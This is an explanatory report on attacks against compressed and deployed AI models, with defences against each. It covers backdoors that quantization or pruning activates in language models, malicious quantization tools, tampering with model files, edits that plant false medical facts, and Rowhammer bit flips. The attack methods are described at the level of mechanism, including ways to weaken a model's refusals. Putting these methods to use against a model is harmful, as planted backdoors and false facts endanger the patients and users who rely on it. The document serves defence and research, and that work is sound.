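Those methods make the attack harder. They divide the weights into groups and search for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error in each group, so changing one weight can affect how the others round. The attacker therefore can't calculate exact ranges as in the example above.

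Egashira and colleagues found that approximate ranges were enough. They freeze some of the weights, including the largest and smallest in each group, and let each remaining weight move only between its value in the malicious model and the value to which it rounds. For example, a malicious weight of 0.2374 that rounds to 0.235 must stay between those two numbers. Moving a weight toward its rounded value reduces the rounding error, so the weight is less likely to round to a different value, though it still can.

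One study tested an attack on three language models and nine GGUF compression types, from 2 to 6 bits. Compared with the full-precision models, the compressed ones produced insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often, inserted content chosen by the attacker 85.0 points more often, and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often. Results for a particular model and compression type can differ from these headline figures. A single published model could carry an attack on all nine types at once.

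In this attack, the volunteer who makes the GGUF file is honest. They download a model that has passed its tests, compress it with an unmodified tool and upload the result, unaware that it now misbehaves. The clinic could confirm that the volunteer is trustworthy and that nobody has altered the file, and still install a harmful model.

Most of these attacks on language models also need no secret trigger phrase. Compression alone switches on the behaviour, which then affects ordinary requests. For example, a clinic's compressed model might insert a recommendation for one company's drug into letters to specialists. Because the behaviour appears in ordinary use, the attack is more harmful than a backdoor that requires a trigger, but also easier to find by testing the compressed file.

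### When the attacker guesses the wrong compression method

A supplier usually doesn't know which compression method a customer will choose. Dardini and colleagues studied this problem with two translation models, NLLB and M2M100, each with more than a billion weights. Their attack was designed to make the models swap the words for friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16 bits, neither model swapped any of the words tested. After 8-bit compression, NLLB swapped 56.0% of them and M2M100 swapped 83.3%. After compression with NF4, a 4-bit method, NLLB swapped 82.3% and M2M100 swapped 85.0%.

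The messages came from templates and another language model, which may have made the swaps easier to learn. Translation quality also fell enough that a careful tester might have noticed, by about 2 to 6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

The researchers then prepared attacks for 8-bit compression and applied other methods instead. The table shows the share of words swapped.

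| Model | 8-bit, as the attacker expected | NF4 (4-bit) | Ordinary 4-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | About 6% |

NLLB's 8-bit result here is much higher than the 56.0% in the main experiment, so the attack's strength also varies between experiments. Switching to a compression method that the attacker hadn't expected clearly helped in most cases, but it isn't a reliable defence, because NLLB still swapped nearly half the words under NF4. When Dardini and colleagues left certain layers out of the clean-up training, NLLB's swap rate under NF4 rose to 71.8%, although the same change made little difference to M2M100.

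*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) proposes an attack that needs less access. The attacker supplies only an adapter (a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task) and doesn't know how the user will quantize the model. A clinic that downloads a well-known model from its original publisher could still be exposed if it adds a stranger's adapter for medical letters.

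### Pruning as the condition

Pruning can activate a backdoor because an attacker can predict which weights a standard method will remove. Suppose a model raises an alarm when a score is negative. One large weight adds 0.30 to the score and four small weights each subtract 0.08, so the total is −0.02 and the model raises the alarm. If the developer prunes the four small weights, the score becomes 0.30 and the model no longer raises the alarm.

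In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, about the size of the clinic's model. They first estimated how likely each weight was to survive pruning. They trained the bad behaviour into the 50% most likely to survive, then cancelled it out by training the 1% or 5% least likely to survive. In many cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the cancelling weights.

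The tests covered three pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The attack's highest success rates after pruning were 95.7% for making a model comply with harmful requests, 98.7% for making it refuse harmless ones and 99.5% for making it insert content the attacker chose. The attacker didn't need to know which of the three methods the user would choose, because the methods tend to remove similar weights.

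Tian and colleagues had already demonstrated backdoors in image networks that pruning activates. Their attacker knew which automatic pruning tool the developer would use but not always how much of the network it would remove, so the attacker trained the backdoor against several pruning levels at once.

### Attacks by whoever compresses the model

A developer might start with a clean model and end up with a backdoored one after compression. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an attack hidden in the quantization tool. Quantization tools often round each weight to the nearest step, but a malicious tool can round some the other way. With a step of 0.1, it could store a weight of 0.14 as 0.2 instead of 0.1.

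QURA adds a trigger to copies of the small set of example inputs that the user gives the tool for calibration. It estimates how rounding each weight affects the model on the clean and triggered versions. It then rounds some weights in the direction that strengthens the backdoor, where this doesn't greatly reduce accuracy, and rounds the rest to preserve the model's normal answers. The attacker needs no access to the original training.

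On the image network VGG-16, QURA reached a 100% success rate and lowered accuracy by 0.8%. Chen and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% in most cases. A preliminary experiment showed a much clearer effect at 4 bits than at 8, because the steps are larger at 4 bits and each change in rounding has more effect. An 8-bit X-ray model would therefore be harder to attack this way than the clinic's 4-bit language model.

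Someone who prunes a model can also plant a backdoor. In *RIBAC*, Phan, Shi and colleagues (2022) started with a clean image network and chose the trigger, the weights to remove and the final weights together. In one experiment, they kept the remaining weights at their original values and changed only the trigger and the choice of which weights to prune. The backdoor still had a very high success rate, with a slight loss of accuracy.

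A developer who still has the clean original model can check for a malicious compression tool or service by repeating the compression with a copy of the tool from a separate source, using the same settings, and comparing the results. A mismatch would need investigation but wouldn't prove an attack, because some legitimate tools also use unusual rounding to improve accuracy, and settings can differ between versions. The comparison doesn't help if the supplier planted the backdoor in the model before compression, since two legitimate tools would both activate it.

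### A hostile teacher model

A student model learns from its teacher's outputs, so an attacker who controls the teacher can poison the student's training without changing any images. The simplest attack is to put images containing the trigger in the training set and have the teacher mislabel them, but a developer who inspects those labels may notice.

A distillation-conditioned backdoor would be less obvious because the teacher would answer correctly even when the trigger was present, and so would pass an accuracy test. Its probabilities, however, would teach the student the wrong rule. For example, a teacher might lower its probability of a collapsed lung from 95% to 60% whenever a chest X-ray had a bright mark near the corner. A student trained on many such X-rays might learn to associate the mark with a lower probability of a collapsed lung, and a brighter mark might then change the student's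 answer.

This example shows how the attack could work, but not how often it would succeed. The evidence from *Qu-ANTI-zation* concerns transfer learning, a different method in which the developer keeps most of the supplier's network and retrains its final layer for a new task. The hidden response to quantization survived retraining because most of the altered weights remained.

In distillation, a student model trained from scratch doesn't copy the teacher's weights. If the teacher misbehaves only when its weights are rounded, a student trained on its full-precision outputs has no obvious way to learn that behaviour. Distillation could therefore remove one kind of backdoor while introducing another. Developers can reduce the risk by using a teacher from a source they trust, training partly on independently checked labels, and testing the student as a new model.

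### Why a backdoor detector may fail on a compressed model

A backdoor detector may stop working if a developer compresses the model before checking it. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five detectors on backdoored image networks and report that quantization to 8 bits reduced the combined detection rate from 20% to 0%. These were ordinary backdoors, triggered by a white square, that worked at every precision. Their success rates were still above 99% at 8 bits.

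The 20% detection rate at full precision is a very weak baseline. Pandey and Ye tested five detectors on two networks of the same design, one for photographs and one for traffic signs. At full precision, only Neural Cleanse found the backdoor, and it did so in both networks. At 8 bits, no detector found it in either network. The study therefore shows one detector failing on two networks, which is much weaker evidence than five good detectors failing because of quantization. Pandey and Ye also used only one type of attack, and they acknowledge that adjusting the detectors' settings might have improved the results.

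It is also unclear how much of each network they quantized, because they used PyTorch's `quantize_dynamic` function without saying which layers it converted. On both networks, accuracy and attack success were identical to one decimal place before and after 8-bit quantization. That could happen if the function converted only the final layer and left the others at 32 bits. If so, the results are weak evidence of how a fully quantized model would behave on a device.

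Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes a network assign every image to a particular class. A class that needs an unusually small change may be the target of a backdoor. On the full-precision photograph network, the change measured 215.6 for the backdoored class, compared with a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit network, it measured 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which disrupts the search. The identical results for all ten classes suggest that the search failed completely and so could not have found the backdoor.

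Their 4-bit test supports this explanation. They rounded the weights but stored them as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the search could still run. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network. It missed the one in the photograph network, but that network's accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%, too low for any developer to ship it.

A developer can do the same with an 8-bit model by storing each rounded weight as a 32-bit number and running the detector on this copy. The copy has the same weights as the model on the device, though other calculations may differ slightly. Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before quantization, which is sensible for ordinary backdoors but would miss one that works only afterwards. A careful developer should therefore check the model both before and after quantization.

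### Repairing a suspicious model

Retraining was the only countermeasure that Hong and colleagues found consistently effective. It moves the weights away from the values the attacker chose, so they no longer round as the attacker planned. A clinic may be unable to retrain a language model with 8 billion weights, so researchers have developed repairs that require little or no training.

QVec, which Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) describe in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, measures how far quantization moves each weight and then moves the original weight a little in the opposite direction:

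repaired weight = original weight − α × (rounded weight − original weight)

The developer chooses α, which sets the strength of the correction, and then quantizes the repaired model. In the opening example, with α = 0.3, the weight of 0.16 becomes 0.148 and now rounds to 0.1. The weight of −0.14 becomes −0.152 and rounds to −0.2. When both inputs are 1, the score is

0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.15

and the alarm returns. The other three combinations of inputs still give the right answers.

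The repair works here because both weights were close to the edge of their ranges. With α = 0.3, a weight rounds differently only if its original rounding error exceeded about 77% of the maximum. An attacker who expected this repair could try to keep the important weights further from the edges, but that would leave less room to hide the bad behaviour.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares several repairs on four language models with about 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The comparison covers three attacks that rely on ranges of weights, three kinds of bad behaviour, and three 4-bit or 8-bit formats. The table shows how often one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, complied with harmful requests under the strongest attack, and its average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

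| Repair | What it does | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.2% | 60.7% |
| Random noise, larger amount | Changes all the weights slightly | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise, smaller amount | Changes them ten times less | 33.1% | 61.8% |
| QVec | Moves weights against the rounding error | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| FlipGuard | Changes weights with large rounding errors | 22.7% | 57.9% |
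| QuantGuard | Searches for safer rounding directions | 0.2% | 61.1% |
| ReQOR, small version | Adds a correction to each layer's output | 2.4% | 62.4% |
| ReQOR, full version | Adds a larger correction | 0.0% | 63.7% |

Several methods nearly eliminate the attack, including plain random noise in the right amount. The comparison may be unfair to QVec because Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 for every model. QVec's own procedure tests several values of α and rejects those that reduce accuracy too much. It then selects the remaining value with the lowest attack success rate, which a developer can't measure without knowing the attack.

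The differences were much larger for an attack that distorts the scale. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.635, so the 8-bit step is 0.005. If the attacker adds a weight of 12.7, the step grows to 12.7 / 127 = 0.1, and every weight smaller than 0.05 rounds to zero. This attack succeeded 68.2% of the time without a repair, 58.7% with random noise, 65.6% with QVec and 69.4% with QuantGuard. It succeeded 6.9% of the time with the small version of ReQOR and 0.3% with the full version.

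ReQOR runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model and, at each layer, calculates what the full-precision layer would have produced from the same input. It finds the main patterns in the differences and adds a small correction that restores the full-precision result for those patterns. The small version increased the models' memory requirements by about 3.2%. The full version increased average memory from 2.81 to 4.90 gigabytes, which gives up much of the benefit of compression.

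ReQOR assumes that the full-precision model is safe. If that model has an ordinary backdoor from poisoned data, ReQOR will tend to preserve it. Seo and colleagues did not test attackers who design a model to defeat the repair, for example by making the differences small on harmless prompts. Their main comparison covers three formats but not GGUF, the format a small clinic is most likely to use.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that QVec doesn't protect against a hostile quantization tool such as QURA. For now, these repairs are best used as an extra precaution on a model that the developer has good reason to trust.

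### Testing the exact file that ships

Tian and colleagues recommend testing the model in its final form. The developer runs the final file on the intended device, or an accurate simulation of it, with the same software and settings. This takes less work than any of the repairs and should come first. If the developer later changes from 8 bits to 4 bits or replaces the compression tool, they must repeat the tests. Once a file passes, the developer can sign it so that the device accepts only that file.

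The test reveals more when the attack needs no trigger, because compression alone activates the bad behaviour and ordinary use will show it. In experiments by Seo and colleagues, an infected Qwen2.5-3B inserted a fast-food chain's name into 22% of its answers. Someone who read 20 answers would have a more than 99% chance of seeing the name at least once. A wrong dose or a subtle preference for one drug would be harder to recognise.

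If the attack also needs a trigger, the compressed model can pass every ordinary test. The developer then has to look for triggers by running a detector on a 32-bit copy of the rounded weights and by testing the compressed model on images with marks in likely places. Neither method is sure to find an unknown trigger, so it still matters who supplied the model and the tool.

A watch maker that trains its own rhythm classifier has no outside supplier, but should still check its compression tool. An X-ray company that starts from a downloaded network should retrain all its layers and test the final 8-bit file separately for each finding. The clinic has the hardest task because its laptop can't run the full-precision model for comparison. A group of clinics or a regional health service could do the comparison on a larger computer, choose one compressed file and distribute it to all its clinics.

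### Evidence from medical models

None of the experiments described here used a medical model. The image studies used small photographs, traffic signs and faces, and the language studies covered general requests, computer code, political text and military translation. They show that the attacks can work, but they don't give a success rate for a chest X-ray model or a model running on a watch.

The mechanism should carry over to medical imaging, since rounding works the same way whatever the model is for. Some of the networks are also similar in size to the X-ray example, such as ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights to the X-ray model's 8 million. But medical images are usually larger and the signs of disease can be faint, so the attack and its effect on accuracy could differ.

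A useful experiment would plant a compression-activated backdoor in a network trained on public chest X-rays, then count how many collapsed lungs the network missed at 32 bits and at 8 bits, with and without the trigger. It would compare these counts with those from an 8-bit network without the backdoor. To show that an attacker could stop a real watch from sending an alert, the experimenter would have to apply the trigger to the raw pulse signal instead of the classifier's input.

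## Models altered after release, in the file or in memory

Model tampering means changing a finished model's file, code or stored weights without authorization. A group of clinics could choose a clean language model, compress it with a trusted tool and test the exact file it plans to use. Someone could still change that file before a laptop loads it, or change the weights in the laptop's memory afterwards.

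Tampering changes a soundly trained model after release, so the developer still has the correct file. A hospital can therefore find many changes by comparing its file with the developer's, and undo them by reinstalling the model. These steps don't help against poisoning, which corrupts the training, because the developer unknowingly ships a faulty model and has no correct copy.

### Adding a branch to a finished network

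The file for a neural network lists the calculations to perform and the weights to use in them. An attacker who can edit the file can add calculations without retraining the network. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, did this to image models inside Android apps. They added a small second network that looks for a trigger in the image, and a switch that chooses between two answers:

output = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × original answer

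Here m is 1 if the small network finds the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an X-ray model gives a film a 0.94 probability of a collapsed lung, and the attacker's answer is 0.01. The output is 0 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.94 = 0.94 without the trigger and 0.01 with it. The original weights don't change.

The trigger detector had 30,625 weights, less than 0.4% of the number in the X-ray example. It took about an hour to train and needed only five photographs of the trigger and a public image collection, not the victim's training data. To test it, the researchers asked 30 people to make the triggers and photograph them indoors, outdoors and in portraits.

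| Trigger | Triggered photos detected | Accuracy, including photos without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 78.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 93.5%, but that figure also counts the times the detector correctly ignored a photo without a trigger. The usual attack success rate, which counts only photos with a trigger, was 89.3% for the best trigger and much lower for the other two. The extra branch added less than 2 milliseconds to each answer and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points in five well-known networks.

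Li and colleagues then tried the attack on 116 apps from Google Play that contained TensorFlow models. It worked on 54, meaning the app still ran normally with the altered model. Of the 62 apps on which it failed, 34 checked whether someone had repackaged them. Most of the others used file formats or inputs that the researchers' tool didn't support. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, reported no problem with any of the 54 altered apps, probably because the attack changes none of the app's ordinary code.

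Several of the 54 were medical, including a skin cancer detector with over 5,000 downloads, an app that confirms whether a patient has taken a medicine, and a screening app for diabetic eye disease with over 500 downloads. The researchers altered only their own copies. An attacker would still have to get the altered app onto a patient's phone, for example by persuading the patient to install it from outside the official store. Some apps are easier targets because they download the model separately or keep it in storage that other apps can write to.

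### Retraining a model taken from an app

An engineer can see an added branch by comparing the network's structure with the original. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, avoided this by changing only the weights. They converted each model back into a trainable form, trained a backdoor into it with images they had collected themselves, and converted it back to the app's format.

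Researchers searched 38,387 apps and could extract 89 models from 66 of them. Of the 40 image classifiers among these models, they understood the labels of only 11 well enough to attack the classifiers. Two of the 11 were medical.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal diseases | 99.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 90.1% | 85.3% | 99.7% |

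The average success rate across all 11 models was 96.4%, compared with 83.9% for the added branch. The pneumonia model lost almost five percentage points of accuracy, which its developer would notice on a test set but a user probably wouldn't.

The trigger Wei and colleagues use is a faint pattern that a neural network computes separately for each image, so the attacker has to alter the digital image before the model receives it. An attacker with access to a hospital's image archive could do that, but for a phone app that photographs a patient's skin, an object placed in front of the camera is a simpler trigger.

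Both attacks begin by reading the model file, and older measurements suggest that this is often easy. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Sun and others in which 41% of machine learning apps left their models unprotected, and researchers could still extract models from 66% of the protected apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a larger study from 2024, in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. These counts show how many models an attacker could study and alter, but not how often anyone has replaced one on a user's phone.

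Studies of apps also miss models built into the operating system. According to *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), Apple devices ship with hundreds of these, and extracting them requires a copy of the firmware or a device with its protections removed. A heart-rhythm model in a watch's system software would probably be harder to replace than one in a downloaded app.

An attacker can also change the code that prepares a model's input, without changing the model itself. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that a 2023 attack of this kind worked on 81.56% of 320 apps built with ML Kit, a set of machine learning tools for phones. Suppose an X-ray program divides each pixel value by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes the 255 to 25,500, every film becomes almost black and the model receives no usable image. A check that covers only the model file would miss this, so a device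 maker needs to protect the surrounding code as well.

### Model files that can run code

An attacker can use some model files to take over the computer that opens them. Python's pickle format, which many PyTorch models use, stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. Those instructions can also call other functions on the computer, so a malicious file can install malware before the model produces any output.

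In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Loading either one opened a connection that let a remote attacker control the computer, and the site's scanner had not flagged the files.

The usual remedy is a format that holds only data. Safetensors, for example, stores the weights and a description of their layout. The GGUF files that the clinic uses also hold data instead of code, but the program that reads them can have a flaw that an attacker could exploit with a malformed file, so the clinic should keep that program up to date. A safe format also does not protect against harmful weights, since a backdoored model consists of numbers like any other.

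Attackers can also disguise malware as weights. The last few binary digits of a 32-bit weight have almost no effect on a model's answers, so they can hold other data. *MalModel* (2024) describes an attack that hides malware in the weights of phone models. It also reports three limitations: the added structure is conspicuous, retraining the model damages the malware, and 8-bit models probably have less room for it.

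### Changing a medical fact in a language model

The clinic's language model stores facts such as drug doses in its weights, not in a list that an attacker could edit, but researchers have learned how to change these facts one at a time. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) treats part of the network as a lookup table. A layer receives numbers that represent a subject, such as insulin, and produces numbers that represent something about it, such as the condition it treats. The attacker calculates the smallest change to the layer's weights that gives a different output for that subject.

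Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.8 and 0.3. The input for insulin is (1, 0) and the input for aspirin is (0, 1). The output for insulin is 0.8, which stands for "treats high blood sugar". An attacker changes the first weight to −0.8, so the output for insulin becomes −0.8, which stands for "treats low blood sugar". The output for aspirin is still 0.3.

The change also affects subjects that resemble insulin. For a related drug with the inputs (0.8, 0.6), it changes the output from 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 to −0.46. Real layers have thousands of inputs, and the method limits these side effects by accounting for which inputs tend to occur together.

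Han and colleagues tested the attack on four language models with 6 to 8 billion weights, about the size of the clinic's, using 1,025 biomedical facts. After an edit, the model became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact, including when the researchers rephrased the sentence. In one example, the altered model described in several contexts how nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar. The model's perplexity on ordinary text did not change.

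GPT-4o wrote the test facts and prompts. A doctor checked 50 entries and judged 47 consistent with the intended false statement, two almost consistent and one inconsistent.

The paper stresses that the attack changes only 1.1% of the weights. In a model with 6 billion weights, that is still about 66 million numbers, eight times as many as in the whole X-ray network. Any comparison with the original file would reveal the change at once, however small the percentage. The attack is hard to detect only for someone who doesn't have the original and relies on testing the model's answers.

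Such tests can easily miss a single false fact. If the clinic's letters could draw on 10,000 medical facts and a tester checks 200 of them at random, the tester has a 2% chance of checking the altered one.

In another experiment, Han and colleagues prepared 1,048 false statements related to questions from the American medical licensing exam. The altered Llama-3 8B answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. Some of the original answers may have been wrong too, so some of these changes may not have added errors. The same method weakened the model's refusals, raising the attack's success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 2% to 58%.

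This attack is more precise than the vaccine-related data poisoning that Alber and colleagues tested, which increased harmful content only slightly. Editing a model file requires no access to the training data and can target a single dose. However, the attacker has to get the edited file to the clinic, for instance by uploading it under a name similar to a well-known model's.

Han and colleagues recommend computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the one the official publisher provides. This works if the clinic downloads the publisher's own file. A GGUF version made by a volunteer will have a different hash even if the volunteer was honest, because compression has changed every part of the file. The clinic then needs a hash from someone who made or tested that version.

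### How much one flipped bit can change

A model can change while in use even if its file passed every check. The computer copies the weights into its working memory, usually DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electrical charge. If a program accesses one row of DRAM cells very rapidly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip between 0 and 1. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to.

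The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the computer stores the number. The 8-bit integer 5 is 00000101 in binary. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. In a 32-bit floating-point number, one group of bits holds an exponent, and flipping the top exponent bit of a small number multiplies it by 2^128. The table shows the effect on 0.05 in three formats.

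| How the computer stores 0.05 | Bit that flips | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer 5, with a step of 0.01 | Top bit | −1.23 |
| 32-bit floating-point number | Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^37 |
| 32-bit integer 250, with a step of 0.0002 | Second-highest bit | About 214,748 |

An error of 10^37 in one weight can outweigh everything else in the network. An 8-bit weight can only change within the range its eight bits allow, so flipping a single bit usually does little harm. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which random Rowhammer flips damaged a 32-bit image network, but the 8-bit version had no weights as vulnerable.

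Attackers did better when they could choose which bits to flip. In another 2019 attack, Rakin, He and Fan read the network's weights and searched for the most damaging flips. They needed an average of 28 flips to ruin a small 8-bit image network. DeepHammer, from 2020, carried out this kind of attack on a real computer using Rowhammer.

Later attacks needed fewer bit flips. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which an average of one critical flip was enough to attack a quantized network. OneFlip, an attack published in 2025, used one flip to plant a backdoor in a full-precision image network. The flip greatly enlarges one weight in the final layer, and the attacker then designs a trigger that activates the neuron feeding into that weight. Accuracy hardly changes because the weight matters little for ordinary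 images. A backdoored model is therefore more dangerous for patients than a ruined one, since nobody has an obvious reason to reload it.

### The numbers that quantization leaves at high precision

Attacks that search for particular bits are difficult because the attacker needs to know the weights and the memory must have a weak cell at each chosen bit. CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, avoids both requirements by targeting the few numbers that a quantized model still stores at high precision.

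One such number is the bias. In an 8-bit image network, the computer usually stores it as a 32-bit integer with a very small step. Flipping bit *k*, counting from 0 at the lowest end, changes the bias by

± step × 2^k

With a step of 0.0002, flipping bit 15 changes the bias by about 6.6. If the outputs of that part of the network normally lie between −2.56 and 2.54, this change pushes all of them to one end of the range, whatever the input. Flipping any higher bit has the same effect, so 17 of the 32 bits would work. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the bias or pick a particular bit.

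Language models have similar weak points in their normalization weights, which keep the numbers inside the network at a workable size. These weights often stay at 32 bits, including in the official GGUF files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. They make up less than 0.04% of the weight bits in the four language models the researchers tested.

That small share explains why random flips had seemed harmless. When Abumandour and colleagues spread 64 random flips over all the bits, the typical accuracy of five out of six image and speech networks barely changed. The sixth, a speech network with 22,600 weights, fell to chance level in 33.4% of runs because high-precision numbers took up 9.7% of its bits. Very small networks can therefore be more vulnerable to random flips than larger ones.

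Flips aimed at the high-precision numbers did far more damage. Each of the six networks fell to chance within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and each of the four language models did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. The typical successful run needed between 2 and 24 flips, depending on the model. These results assume that every bit the attacker selects flips, but real memory has weak cells only in certain places.

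Accepting any of many bits makes this much less of an obstacle. Suppose one memory cell in 100 million can flip, and the attacker searches 1 GB of memory, which holds 262,144 pages of 4 KB. The chance of finding a weak cell at one exact position within a page is about 0.26%. If any of 1,000 positions will do, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^(262,144 × 1,000) ≈ 93%

In simulations of memory with one weak cell per 100 million, CoarseHammer reduced the networks' accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never succeeded. Most memory has more weak cells than this. Abumandour and colleagues cite a survey of 40 DDR4 memory modules that found between 11 and about 206,500 per 100 million.

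### Results on a real computer

The researchers also ran the attack on an Intel desktop with current software and a built-in defence against Rowhammer. The attacking program had no special privileges. It first looked for weak cells in its own memory, then got the operating system to reuse that memory for the victim's model. The table shows typical accuracy when the attack used 16 pages with weak cells.

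| Model | Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN (spoken commands) | 22,600 | 92.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| ResNet8 (small photographs) | 77,700 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 (is a person in view?) | 211,000 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 50% |
| ResNet18 (small photographs) | 11.2 million | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 (small photographs) | 23.5 million | 96.1% | 21.6% | 11.2% |
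| Four language models | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 56.5% to 63.3% | 25.0% | 25% |

The smallest networks, DS-CNN and ResNet8, were harder to hit. When the attacker used only four pages, they received a flip in fewer than half of the attempts because their high-precision numbers take up so little of a page. Stronger compression didn't prevent the attack, which succeeded 96% of the time in simulations of ideal placement on two GGUF versions of a Llama model, at about 4 and 6 bits. Continued training during the attack helped only some networks, and four of the six tested still fell to chance accuracy in every run.

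A Rowhammer attacker must run a program on the same computer as the model, know the network's architecture, and find the vulnerable weights in DRAM. These conditions rule out many medical devices. A hospital workstation or clinic laptop could meet them if someone installed a hostile program under an ordinary user account. Microcontrollers normally keep their weights in flash storage or another kind of memory instead of DRAM, so Rowhammer doesn't apply to them.

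CoarseHammer also sabotages a model without letting the attacker choose its answers. A triage model reduced to chance accuracy would delay patients until somebody noticed, but the attacker could not use it to target one patient undetected. Staff could catch the fault with a short routine test, such as running ten reference films, five with a collapsed lung and five without. A model stuck on one answer would get five wrong. Reloading the intact file then restores the weights, although the attacker can repeat the attack until someone removes the malicious program.

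### Defences against flipped bits

Many earlier defences protect the 8-bit weights but leave the high-precision numbers unprotected. Others limit how large a network's intermediate values can become. Abumandour and colleagues found that one of these, Ranger, did not change the attack's success rate. The 8-bit network already cuts off values at almost the same limits, and a damaged bias pushes values up to the limit without exceeding it.

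They also tested DeepDyve, which runs a smaller checking model alongside the main one and repeats the calculation if the two disagree. After 20 bit flips in each model, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs. Repeating the calculation didn't help because the weights were still wrong. However, a sudden rise from the normal 9% would be a clear warning, and a system could recover by reloading the model.

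Protecting the high-precision numbers should take little extra memory because there are so few of them. If a program kept three copies of each and used the majority value, a language model would need less than 0.1% more memory, and DS-CNN, the worst case, would need about 19% more. The idea is untested, and the copies would have to be in different parts of memory so that the same attack couldn't reach them all.

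Error-correcting memory works at a lower level, storing extra check bits with each group of data bits. If a single bit flips, the memory uses the pattern of mismatches to identify the bit and reverse it. The common version corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two. With three or more, it may miss the error or change the wrong bit.

Error correction should therefore stop most isolated flips, but a determined attacker may get past it. Abumandour and colleagues note that other researchers have produced Rowhammer flips on memory with this protection. Many ordinary laptops and desktops lack error-correcting memory. It is reasonable to require it when buying an X-ray workstation, since it also protects against accidental memory errors.

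### Proving that a flip can't change the answer

Testing every possible bit flip is impractical for all but tiny networks. A heart-rhythm classifier with 100,000 8-bit weights has 800,000 bits, so a developer would have to test 800,000 altered versions to cover single flips and about 320 billion to cover pairs.

Zhang and colleagues developed a tool, BFAVerifier, that checks many possible bit flips at once. Flipping one bit of the weight 5 can change it to 4, 7, 1, 13, 21, 37, 69 or −123. The tool replaces the weight with the whole range from −123 to 69 and calculates the range of outputs that could result. If the correct answer scores highest throughout the output range, no single flip of that weight can change it. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the weight range includes values that no single flip could produce. The tool then turns the question into an exact optimization problem,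 which takes longer to solve.

The method was up to 30 times faster than checking each altered network separately, and it proved that most of the ordinary networks tested were safe from the bit flips considered. The networks had between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons and used 4 to 8 bits per weight. They recognised handwritten digits or advised aircraft on avoiding collisions.

A proof covers only a stated set of inputs, such as one image with small changes in brightness, so it doesn't cover every future X-ray. By default, it also assumes that the attacker changes only one weight or bias. But on the desktop, CoarseHammer flipped an average of about three to twelve bits in the image and speech networks when it used 16 memory pages.

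Zhang and colleagues also assume that the network stores its biases at the same low precision as its weights, but real software stores them at 32 bits, which is why CoarseHammer succeeds. A proof for the simplified network would therefore not cover the real one. A maker of a small rhythm classifier could still use this approach, but would have to model every number in the format the device uses.

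### Faults on microcontrollers

An attacker holding a microcontroller can disturb it directly. Huckelberry and colleagues describe attacks that use electromagnetic pulses, laser light, or brief changes to the power supply or clock signal to flip a bit or make the processor skip an instruction. In a heart-rhythm patch, the program might count irregular sequences correctly but skip the instruction that sends the alert. Checking the model's weights would not reveal the fault, because the model would have given the right answer.

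Huckelberry and colleagues write that these attacks are often costly, need detailed knowledge of the chip and equipment on the scale of a nation state, and can break the device. This describes precise lasers better than changes to the power supply, which they say attackers often make with another microcontroller or a programmable chip. Even so, each attack affects only the device in the attacker's hands, so attackers are most likely to use it in a laboratory, to get past a chip's protections and learn something that applies to every device of the same model.

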